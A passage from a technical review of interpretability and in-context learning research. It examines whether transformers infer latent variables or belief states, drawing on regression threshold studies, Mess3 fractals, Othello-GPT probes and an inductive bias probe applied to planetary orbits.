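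N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. They estimate K_mem and K_gen, the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, by compressing the code and data for each and measuring the file size. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the outputs of trained transformers. The exponent 1 − α is below one because each batch of training data adds less evidence than the last.

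Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the formula favours ridge regression. As N grows, the better fit of list averaging starts to outweigh its complexity. With a list of moderate length, a transformer should therefore handle new rules at first and later lose the ability, as experiments had already found. A longer list delays the change because it raises K_mem and shrinks ΔL. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the complexity gap to ΔL would quadruple the amount of training before the change.

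Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification task and on drawing coloured balls from urns. They used 72 combinations of settings, with 11 training runs for each. In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions, including in runs they had not used to fit the constants. Wider networks memorised more, which corresponds to a smaller β in the formula. Raventós and colleagues likewise observed that the threshold rises when small models get more capacity.

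In three of the classification settings, however, the formula worked only after Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the measured complexity of the generalising predictor by five. They also fitted it only to sequences from the training tasks, so it does not yet cover predictions on new tasks, the more interesting case.

The two groups disagree about what would happen with unlimited training. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model for two million steps, and above its threshold it kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim false, because in their runs the models also approached list averaging, and did so faster. But a model can approach both predictors at once, and the distance to ridge regression was still shrinking over the training they report for their longest lists. Under their formula, the switch to memorising can take arbitrarily long when the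 two predictors nearly agree. Their models also kept generalising over 100,000 steps with only 256 or 512 rules, so the threshold depends on the set-up and the length of training.

For the latent-concept account, the regression results mean that the concepts a network seems to average over need not be the ones in its training data. The results are less informative about what the network computes internally, because a network can give the same answers as ridge regression without computing ŵ.

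### A bottleneck between the examples and the question

A model can predict without estimating a rule by averaging the examples' outputs, giving more weight to examples whose inputs are similar to the new one. Attention is well suited to this. But with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), this method would fail at x = 3, where the rule y = 2x gives 6, because an average of 2 and 4 can't exceed 4. If transformers rely on such shortcuts, forcing them to infer the rule should improve their predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

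Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this by splitting the transformer in two. The first part reads the examples and compresses them into one short vector, the bottleneck. The second part receives this vector and the new input, and can't look back at the examples. The researchers compared this model with an ordinary transformer that had about the same number of parameters and could attend directly to both the examples and the new input. Both models learned to predict the output for a single new input after 16 to 128 examples, so neither was trained on next-token prediction.

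The tasks all had a known latent variable or something close to one:

- In regression, the outputs came from a linear rule, a small neural network, a sum of three sine waves, a random smooth curve or a simulated nerve cell.
- In classification, a linear rule or a small neural network determined the probability of each label.
- In Raven's matrices, a puzzle from IQ tests, the model had to complete a grid by finding the rule behind it.
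- In Alchemy, it had to predict how potions would transform stones, given a hidden set of rules.
- In gene targeting, it had to fill in missing gene activity in real cells, where the latent variable was which genes the experimenters had targeted.

Mittal and colleagues tested generalisation in most of the regression and classification tasks by drawing new inputs from a distribution three times as wide as in training. For the last three tasks, they instead tested the models on new combinations of parts that had each appeared in training, such as new pairs of targeted genes.

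On familiar data, all the models did about equally well. On the wider range of inputs, every model's regression predictions became much worse, though the ordinary transformer's worsened slightly less than the others'. In classification and on new combinations, the models generalised fairly well, and the bottleneck gave no clear advantage.

A linear probe nevertheless recovered the true latent variable from the bottleneck with high accuracy in most tasks, and far better than from the raw examples. The main exceptions were the tasks in which the latent variable was a neural network's full set of weights. In Alchemy, the researchers also replaced the part of the bottleneck that carried one component of the hidden rules with the corresponding part from another run, and the predictions changed to match the new rules. They searched the ordinary transformer for a part they could swap in the same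 way and found none, though the information might have been spread over many layers and positions.

Mittal and colleagues then tried two changes to locate the failure. Training the bottleneck directly to represent the true latent variable made almost no difference. Replacing the second network with the correct formula, which in linear regression means multiplying the inferred w by x, gave good predictions on the wider range in most tasks. The neural-network regression task was again an exception, probably because its latent variable is so hard to infer.

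So the models inferred the rule but applied it badly. In the simplest task, x was a single number, and the second network only had to multiply it by a slope. It probably failed because the training loss doesn't distinguish multiplication from the many functions that behave like it near zero, where the training inputs lay, but differ from it further out.

This result qualifies the latent-concept account without refuting it. The posterior predictive formula multiplies the probability of each concept by the probability of the next token given that concept, and a network has to learn both. A network that infers the concept correctly still won't predict well on unfamiliar inputs if it has learned the second probability only for familiar ones. The result doesn't conflict with the threshold experiments, because they tested new rules on the usual range of inputs.

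### Estimating hidden weights layer by layer

A network that infers a latent variable needs a procedure for doing so. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* works one out for sequences in which each token depends on one of the last m tokens. A table shared by all sequences gives the probability of each token given the token it depends on. Sequences differ in how often that earlier token is one step back, two steps back and so on. These frequencies are the latent variable, and their exact Bayesian estimate has no closed form.

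The procedure first treats all m distances as equally likely and divides the credit for each token among them. Suppose m is 2 and the table gives the current token a probability of 0.6 after the token one step back and 0.2 after the token two steps back. The first distance gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 of the credit and the second gets 0.25. The procedure then averages these shares over the whole sequence. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, the estimated weights are proportional to exp(0.7β) and exp(0.3β), where β is a constant learned in training. With β = 2, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The prediction mixes the table's rows for the last two tokens in those proportions.

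This is one step of mirror descent, a method that improves a set of probabilities by multiplying each by a factor and rescaling them to sum to one. A transformer can carry out this step with three attention layers. The first computes the shares of credit and writes them to the residual stream, the second averages them, and the third uses the resulting weights to attend to recent tokens. The answer is close to the Bayesian one when there is little evidence. On longer sequences it moves further from the Bayesian answer, and a few more steps bring it closer.

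D'Angelo and Flammarion, who devised the procedure, report that transformers trained from scratch developed similar attention patterns, tables and predictions. Deeper transformers performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. This match in performance is weaker evidence, because another method could perform equally well.

This supports the latent-concept account more directly than the regression results do, because it locates the estimate of the latent variable in the network. The next-token account is also partly right here, because the table stored in the weights is an ordinary record of which tokens follow which, and the latent variable determines how the network applies it.

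### Predicting a transformer's mistakes

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) avoid the argument over priors by drawing new hidden parameters for every training sequence, so there is no list of them to memorise. A single ideal predictor, which they call informed Bayes, then minimises the training loss. It has the right prior over the parameters but has to infer their values from the sequence.

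In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden values that change independently of each other. The matching of labels to pairs differs in every sequence. Feder and Urbanke measured the extra loss compared with a predictor that is given all the parameters. After 1,024 tokens, it was 0.038 bits per token for a Bayesian predictor informed of the pair structure and 0.124 for one that ignores it. Two-layer transformers scored 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, so they apparently missed the pair structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 in both runs. Since depth and training changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

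They also tested networks outside their training conditions. They trained one network on sequences of pairs with a fixed labelling, then shuffled the labels in the test without indicating the change. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes, which still assumes the old labelling, had an extra loss of 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer had 2.309. In another test, they changed the hidden parameters partway through a sequence. The predicted extra loss from changing both halves of the pair was 0.345 bits, twice that from changing one, and the measured extra loss was 0.350 bits.

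Predicting a network's errors this closely is impressive, but the two results mainly show that the network treats the halves of a pair separately. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the halves separately and symmetrically would show the doubling, and much the same seems true of the final loss after shuffling.

A third test bears more directly on the next-token account. When a token appears for the first time in a sequence, there is no record of what follows it. In one family of sources, all tokens tend to be followed by the same few others, so what followed earlier tokens helps predict what follows a new one. In one such test, after 64 tokens, a predictor that used only the token counts had a loss 0.211 bits higher than informed Bayes, compared with 0.012 bits for the transformer. Where the sources had no shared tendency, the transformer's predictions of what follows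 a new token were almost uniform, as they should be, while using the counts made predictions worse.

The transformer therefore does something better than tallying tokens, and what it does depends on the structure its training sequences shared, as we would expect from the latent-concept account. But Feder and Urbanke caution that matching a Bayesian predictor's loss does not show that a network computes a posterior. They propose testing a network design that learns which tokens to select, accumulates the statistics exactly and turns them into a forecast using the known formula for the family of sources.

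## Hidden states that encode probabilities over hidden causes

A more direct approach is to look for the posterior inside the network. This is easiest with artificial data, because researchers who know the process that generated the data can calculate the correct probabilities for every context and compare them with the network's internal vectors. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this for two small processes in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. *I Predict Therefore I Am* instead presents a theorem about networks trained on text generated by latent concepts. Both papers claim that a linear map connects the vectors to a posterior.

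### Updating a belief

The main process, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it either stays in its current state, with probability 0.9, or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each, and then emits a token. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85 and B and C with probability 0.075 each. In the same way, state 2 mostly emits B and state 3 mostly emits C.

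An observer who knows these numbers but has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the second token is B, the observer adjusts these probabilities for a possible move between states, multiplies each by the probability of B in that state, then rescales them to sum to one.

| State | Belief after A | Allowing for a move | Times probability of B | Belief after A B |
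|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

If the order is B A instead, the first two beliefs swap. This makes Mess3 a better test than coin flips, because a network that only counted tokens could not distinguish A B from B A.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The point moves as each new token updates the probabilities.

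Seeing an A moves every point in the triangle into a smaller triangle near the corner for state 1. An observer who had been certain of state 2 or state 3 would then give state 1 a probability of 0.374, the lowest possible after an A. B and C do the same near the other two corners. The three smaller triangles overlap slightly at their edges but leave a gap in the middle, where no state has a probability as high as 0.374.

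The next token shrinks this whole picture, including the gap, into one of the three smaller triangles. Since the token could be A, B or C, three distorted copies of the gap now surround the original. Each further token adds smaller copies, producing a fractal. A string of As, Bs and Cs looks nothing like this fractal, so it is a demanding prediction that a network trained on such strings should contain it.

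### Finding the triangle in the network

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences of up to ten tokens, without giving it the hidden states. Its residual stream has 64 numbers at each position. For each possible context, they took the final-layer vector a and the correct belief b. They then used linear regression across all contexts to find the matrix W and vector c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b.

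The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the vectors form the predicted fractal in that plane. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical error is about 0.02 on the probability scale.

A regression with 64 inputs could in principle fit well by chance, though this was unlikely because it has only 65 adjustable numbers for each state and there are 88,572 possible contexts of one to ten tokens. They also ran controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which context belonged to which point, the regression mapped every vector to the centre of the triangle, as it should when there is no relationship to find. The fractal was absent early in training and became sharper as the prediction loss fell.

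A more serious objection is that the fractal may just reflect the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1), and the same formula links B to state 2 and C to state 3. A plot of the correct next-token probabilities is therefore the same fractal at about two-thirds the size. Any network that predicts Mess3 well has to compute these probabilities, whether or not it represents anything more. The regression does show that the beliefs are available in linear form, which isn't automatic, because the output layer works with logarithms of probabilities. But Mess3 can't show that a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token.

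### Equal predictions, different beliefs

In the other process, Random-Random-XOR, different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same probabilities for the next token. The process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer has worked out where the groups of three begin and has just seen the first bit of a group. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. But the next two bits together will be 00 or 11 if the first bit was 0, and 01 or 10 if it was 1. The observer therefore has to keep track of the first bit to predict the third correctly after seeing the second.

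This process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give identical next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. When they joined the vectors from all the layers, a linear map recovered the beliefs well.

They also measured how far apart each pair of beliefs was in the space that the regression had found. The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, and the distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. The main finding is that the regression succeeded in reproducing the beliefs. The comparison of distances is less independent of that finding than it looks, because they had fitted the regression to reproduce the beliefs.

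The Mess3 controls would be useful for this case too, because the result could more easily be due to chance. There are at most 2,046 contexts of up to ten bits, and the joined vector has at least 256 numbers. If the result holds up, the network keeps information that has no bearing on the next token, which is hard to explain with the simplest next-token account.

Shai and colleagues point out that a difference irrelevant to the next token can matter for a later one, so a predictor that discards it will eventually make worse predictions. This amounts to a proof that a recurrent network must keep such differences to predict as well as possible, because it carries forward only one internal state. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less obvious for a transformer, where later positions can look back at the original tokens and work out the difference then.

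It also makes sense that the final layer loses the distinctions, because its vector only has to produce the next-token probabilities. Good prediction doesn't require a linear encoding. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear encoding therefore results from the kind of solution that training tends to find.

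None of this shows that the network uses the beliefs. Shai and colleagues did not alter these beliefs to see whether the predictions changed, and they say they have not tested whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating.

### How attention approximates the update

Later work from the same group partly fills that gap. Shai and co-author Paul Riechers founded the research organisation Simplex, which summarised three further projects in July 2025.

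One project examined an apparent conflict between Bayesian updating and attention. Bayesian updating is sequential, because each new belief depends on the last, whereas attention handles all earlier positions at once and adds up what it takes from each. A single attention layer can therefore only produce a sum of separate contributions from earlier tokens. The group worked out the best beliefs that such a sum can represent, which form a different pattern in the triangle from the full fractal.

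In networks trained on Mess3, the vectors formed roughly this restricted pattern after the first attention layer. The fractal appeared after the next part of the network, which processes each position separately. The theory also predicted how strongly each position should attend to earlier ones. In Mess3 with the probabilities above, the chance of a move between states shrinks any difference between two beliefs by 15% per step, so a token's influence should fade at about that rate with distance.

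This result also shows that the network must have done some of the non-linear computation itself. The usual worry about probes is that the network stores only a record of the tokens and the probe computes the rest. A linear probe on such a record can only add up contributions from the tokens, as a single attention layer does, and these sums give a visibly different pattern.

Another project extends belief updating to data from several sources, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Python code. A predictor then has to infer both which source is active and what state that source is in, and Simplex argues that in-context learning follows from this. In its example, a network is trained on flips of 29 coins, with probabilities of heads from 1/30 to 29/30, and then tested on the fair coin. Before any flips, the ideal prediction is a 50% chance of heads, and the expected loss is 1 bit. After one head, the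 ideal prediction rises to 65.6%, because coins biased towards heads have become more probable, and the expected loss on the next flip rises to 1.073 bits. The first flip therefore makes predictions worse, and they recover only after more flips. Simplex reports the same temporary rise in loss in trained networks. As with the earlier coin experiments, though, someone who kept a tally and started by weakly assuming that the coin was fair would show much the same rise.

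The last project complicates the idea that networks infer hidden causes. An ordinary hidden-state model would need infinitely many states to generate some processes, but a more general kind of model, which includes quantum systems, can describe the same processes with only a few numbers. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on data from these processes developed internal vectors that matched the shorter description. Those numbers play the same role in prediction as beliefs about hidden states, but they need not be probabilities.

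This fits the original paper's point that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences. Training a network on the sequences alone cannot identify which model produced them. The network can still encode a compact summary of the probabilities of all possible continuations. When the process has few hidden states, that summary may coincide with a posterior over them. It seems safer to describe the Mess3 result in these terms than to say that the network has discovered the causes.

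All these experiments used small artificial processes. For ordinary text, the number of possible hidden states would far exceed the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so the model would have to compress any belief, and nobody could calculate the correct one for comparison. Shai and colleagues make the same point about board games such as Othello, where the belief state is the position on the board. In July 2025, Simplex said it was taking the work towards large language models.

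### A theorem about latent concepts

*I Predict Therefore I Am* avoids having to list the hidden states. It assumes that some set of discrete concepts c lies behind a text, such as its language, topic and tense. The concepts can influence each other in any pattern without loops. Together they generate the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ over c of p(x | c) × p(y | c) × p(c)

Here c stands for a complete combination of concept values, such as "French, sport, past tense". In this model, once c is known, the context gives no further help in predicting the next token.

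A language model takes the dot product of its final vector f(x) with an output vector u(y) for each token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·u(y)). The theorem assumes that training has made these probabilities exactly right.

The proof begins with Bayes' rule, which gives p(y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | c) / p(c | x, y) for any c. Taking logarithms, and averaging over c with weights p(c | y), gives

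log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b(y) − h(x, y)

where b(y) doesn't depend on the context and h(x, y) is the average of log p(c | x, y) with the same weights. The left-hand side equals f(x)·u(y) minus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes that term:

f(x)·[u(y) − u(y₀)] = Σ [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + constant − [h(x, y) − h(x, y₀)]

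Each choice of y gives one such equation. If f(x) has 4,096 entries, then 4,096 suitable tokens besides y₀ are enough to solve for it. The tokens are suitable if the differences between their output vectors are linearly independent, which the paper calls the diversity condition. If the last bracket is also small enough to ignore, the solution is

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x)] + b

The square brackets contain the log posterior for every combination of concepts, and the matrix A and vector b are the same for all contexts. This would explain why linear probes work so well on language models. It would also explain why adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state can change one property of its output, such as its language, because the addition would shift the log posterior of the corresponding concept.

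The *I Predict Therefore I Am* abstract on the ICLR conference site describes the linear map as invertible, but the abstract in the full text omits the word. The omission is correct. With 27 yes-or-no concepts there are about 134 million combinations, and a linear map from that many numbers to 4,096 can't be invertible because many different posteriors would give the same vector.

### The term that has to vanish

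The approximation depends on the bracket containing h, which vanishes under the proof's three conditions. First, the context and next token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts, so that ε, the total probability of all concept combinations except the most likely one, approaches zero. Second, the chosen tokens must give nearly the same distribution over concepts, with the distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀) shrinking faster than 1/|log ε|. Third, replacing one chosen token with another must barely change log p(c | x, y) for any combination c.

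The two document types from the start of this report show why these conditions matter. Type A produces "x" with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.1. After "x x", the log-odds of type A are log 81 = 4.394. The first term on the right of the equation is 0.8 × 4.394 = 3.516, but the correct log-odds of another "x" are 2.093. After ten x's, the term is 17.6 and the correct value is 2.197. Once type A is almost certain, each further "x" keeps raising its log-odds but barely changes the prediction, so no fixed linear map can convert one into the other.

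The theorem excludes this example because a single "x" or "y" is strong evidence about the type. We can try to satisfy the condition by making the tokens less informative, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. At the same posterior odds of 81 to 1, the first term is then 0.439 and the correct value is 0.196. The error has fallen from 1.42 to 0.24, but it is still larger than the correct value. The conditions make the error small partly by making all the quantities small, which weakens the theorem considerably. In this example, the linear formula works well when the type is still quite uncertain. At odds of 2 to 1, it gives 0.069 and the correct value is 0.067.

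So the theorem doesn't explain the fractal, even though both results concern linear maps. The fractal consists mostly of uncertain beliefs, such as 0.593 for the most likely state after A B, while the theorem's approximation applies to near-certain ones. Shai and colleagues also recovered probabilities, whereas the theorem concerns their logarithms, and a vector that is linear in one is not generally linear in the other. In Random-Random-XOR, some beliefs give a state a probability of exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which a finite vector can't represent.

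### Testing the theorem on language models

In simulations with known binary concepts, a small network that was not a transformer filled in a missing variable from the others. A linear classifier recovered the concepts from the network's vectors more accurately when the network received more observed variables, as the theorem implies.

Nobody knows the full set of concepts behind real text, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theorem on language models. They used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one concept, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", or "April" and "avril". For each concept, they averaged the difference between the two words' final-layer vectors and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart. If the theorem holds, each concept's classifier should line up with that concept's difference vector and much less with the other 26.

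This is roughly what they found in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. The pattern remained when they calculated the differences from one half of the word pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels as a baseline, and concluded from the contrast that the alignment was not due to chance. Eight new concepts, including truth and toxicity, gave similar results.

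The experiment is good evidence that these concepts have their own directions in the final layer, but weak evidence that position along a direction measures a log posterior. If two groups of vectors are well separated, a linear classifier will tend to point from one group to the other, whatever quantity the vectors encode. A stronger test would vary the evidence a passage gives for a concept, for instance by adding French words one at a time, and check whether the vector moves in proportion to the change in log probability.

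The researchers also tried to check the theorem's conditions directly. They took the outputs of the 27 classifiers for each input and rescaled them to sum to one, as a stand-in for the posterior. The distances between concepts were at most 0.294. Their estimate of ε was 0.7473, which means the most likely concept had only about a quarter of the probability. They describe this value as small, but the theorem needs ε to be close to zero. They also chose it from the most favourable end of the range, and the probability was even less concentrated for 95% of inputs.

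They then multiplied each distance by |log ε|. The products were all below 0.09, which they take as a sign that the error is negligible. But the products are small largely because ε is near one, where its logarithm is near zero. If ε were 0.01, which would suit the theorem better, the largest product would be 1.35. The estimate is not strong evidence against the theorem either, because rescaling treats the concepts as mutually exclusive, although a word can be both plural and French.

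The other assumptions also look doubtful for real text. After "San", the next word is often "Francisco", so the previous word still matters even when the topic and language are known. The model can allow for this only by counting "the last word was San" as a concept, and with enough concepts of that kind the posterior is little more than a record of the context. A short passage such as "add 5 ml of" could come from several types of document, so ε is not small. And among several thousand tokens, many will differ greatly in which concepts they make likely, since one German word is enough to make German the likely language. The researchers acknowledge that the condition on tokens is hard to verify. They add that the theorem covers only the last layer, although other studies often find concepts most clearly in the middle ones.

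### Differences that the output layer ignores

Another complication is that the diversity condition requires every direction in the final vector to affect the output. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* constructs a two-part vector that violates this requirement. One part gives the correct next-token probabilities. The other takes a random step with every token, but the output layer gives it no weight, so the token loss stays at its minimum however far this part drifts.

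This matters for systems that reason by feeding an internal vector back into the network several times before they produce a token. Suppose such a system has learned the best rule for predicting its next vector from the current one. The rule can't anticipate the random steps, so it predicts no change in the drifting part, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one step adds 0.01, a hundred steps add 1. A low token loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the vectors will stay accurate when the system runs on its own internal states. Low error in predicting the next vector doesn't guarantee good token predictions either. A vector that never changes is easy to predict perfectly, but it leaves the model able to do no better than guess tokens by their overall frequency.

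These are mathematical constructions, and the paper does not measure whether trained language models drift in this way. Large models have many more tokens than dimensions, so a direction with no effect on the output is unlikely. A direction with a very small effect is more plausible, and the token loss would do little to constrain it.

The beliefs in Random-Random-XOR also differ in ways that do not affect the prediction of the next token but help predict later ones. The next-token loss at a single position cannot distinguish this useful information from random drift. Researchers would have to change the part of the vector that encodes these differences and see whether the predictions at later positions change.

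## Board positions and planetary orbits: whether the model keeps the full state

Mess3 has three hidden states. The board game Othello has an enormous number, but anyone who knows the rules can still work out the state from the sequence of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, such as "C5" or "E3". The board position is a latent variable because it determines which moves are legal but doesn't appear in the record.

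### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the moves, with no other information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game beginning with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

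They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. A two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. The encoding appeared nonlinear because of the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear encoding in the same network by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These labels suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same on every turn.

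To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its internal vectors until the probe's output for one chosen square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second test is particularly good evidence that the network doesn't just rely on a record of which moves follow which, because no training game could have led to those boards.

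*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. But a network could store and use a lot of information about the board without storing all of it, and it might use the board only to learn legal moves.

### The inductive bias probe

A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when the data would allow several. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this bias to test whether a network organises sequences by their true state. If it does, it should need few examples to learn a new task that depends only on the state, and it should give the same answer for any two sequences that end in the same state.

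Their inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label a small set of sequences, usually 100, according to the states they end in.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network on that set.
4. Record the copy's predictions on other sequences.

They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and then calculate two measures:

respecting state = probability that two predictions agree, given that the sequences end in the same state

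distinguishing state = 1 − probability that two predictions agree, given that the sequences end in different states

In one of their small test cases, a marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The token R moves it right, L moves it left and S leaves it in place. L is illegal at position 1 and R at position 5. The sequences "R" and "R R L" end at position 2, and "R R" and "R S R" end at position 3. There are four ways to label these two positions, and the table shows what three imaginary networks might predict for the four sequences, in the order listed.

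| Predictions depend on | Both labelled 0 | 2 is 0, 3 is 1 | 2 is 1, 3 is 0 | Both labelled 1 | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Last token | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Legal next tokens | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, for example, six of the eight comparisons between sequences that end at the same position agree. Twelve of the sixteen comparisons between different positions also agree, so the score for distinguishing state is 0.25. Even a perfect network scores only 0.50 on this measure, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

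The last row shows why both measures are needed. All three tokens are legal at positions 2 and 3, so a network that tracked only the legal tokens would always give the same answers for two sequences at the same position, but it couldn't tell position 2 from position 3.

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on real networks. All five types they trained on the line always gave a legal token as their top prediction. On the rescaled measures, the transformer scored 0.483 for respecting state and 0.677 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921. The transformer consistently scored worst of the five. The other four carry a summary forward from token to token, so, as with Random-Random-XOR, they have more need to store the state than a transformer does.

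### Boards with the same legal moves

On Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored 0.703 for respecting the board position and 0.624 for distinguishing positions. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it was grouping boards by their legal next moves, since different boards can allow the same moves.

They therefore split the second measure in two. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of different boards with different legal moves and 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, so the fine-tuned copies were more likely to treat boards alike when their legal moves matched. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, the researchers took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but still allowed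 exactly the right set of next moves.

The next-token account predicts this grouping of boards by their legal moves. Each move in the training games is chosen at random from the legal ones, so two boards with the same legal moves have the same next-token distribution, and telling them apart does not reduce the loss on the next move. On the latent-concept account, we would expect a network to keep them separate, because the same move can flip different discs on the two boards and leave them with different legal moves.

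Finding the legal moves in a new game requires something close to a board, so the next-token account fits here only if the network learns something more sophisticated than an n-gram table. The evidence for this version of the account is mixed. A network that tracked only legal moves would score zero on boards with the same legal moves, and 0.458 is well above that. Losses on later moves also send gradient back to the current position, which puts some pressure on the network to preserve the difference between such boards. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other pairs do, so a network might confuse them because they look similar. Comparing pairs that differ by the same number of discs would help to separate these explanations.

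A more serious problem is that the probe gives good scores to transformers that have never been trained on Othello. Vafa and colleagues also trained copies from random starting weights on the same small datasets. These scored 0.708 for respecting state and 0.843 for distinguishing it, so training on Othello made no difference to the first measure and lowered the second. Yet the transformer trained on Othello was much better at new tasks that depend on the board. It learned to predict whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one with random starting weights. On whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Training on moves had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the probe didn't measure.

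Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on these tasks. They combine the two measures into one score, respecting ÷ (1 − distinguishing), and report that its correlation with the loss is between 0.46 and 0.97 on three tasks, without saying whether the correlations are positive or negative. Recalculating them from the published scores gives almost the same values, all positive, so networks with higher probe scores tended to have higher losses, meaning they performed worse. A simple recurrent network with random starting weights has a large influence on this result, because it had by far the highest score, about 22.8, and one of the worst losses on every task. Without it, the correlations are still positive on the two tasks with the weakest and strongest reported figures.

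The Othello scores also come from a narrow set of sequences, 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board. The researchers chose them so that a network couldn't identify the final position just from which squares the players had used. As the new training data increased from 10 to 500 labelled examples, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.363 to 0.853, and its score for respecting them fell from 0.862 to 0.578. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the board the original network stores.

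### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to planets, to test whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the variables in Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law under which the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

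The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, with up to ten planets each, and contained 20 billion tokens. Each sequence gave the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

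Newton's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To probe the transformer, the researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple linear functions of this state, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. If the transformer organised orbits by Newton's state, the copies should have made similar predictions for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle did, but the match was poor.

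They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. Trained on 1% of the correct forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the transformer's predictions. One sample gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None of the five samples gave Newton's law, whereas the oracle's predictions gave it every time.

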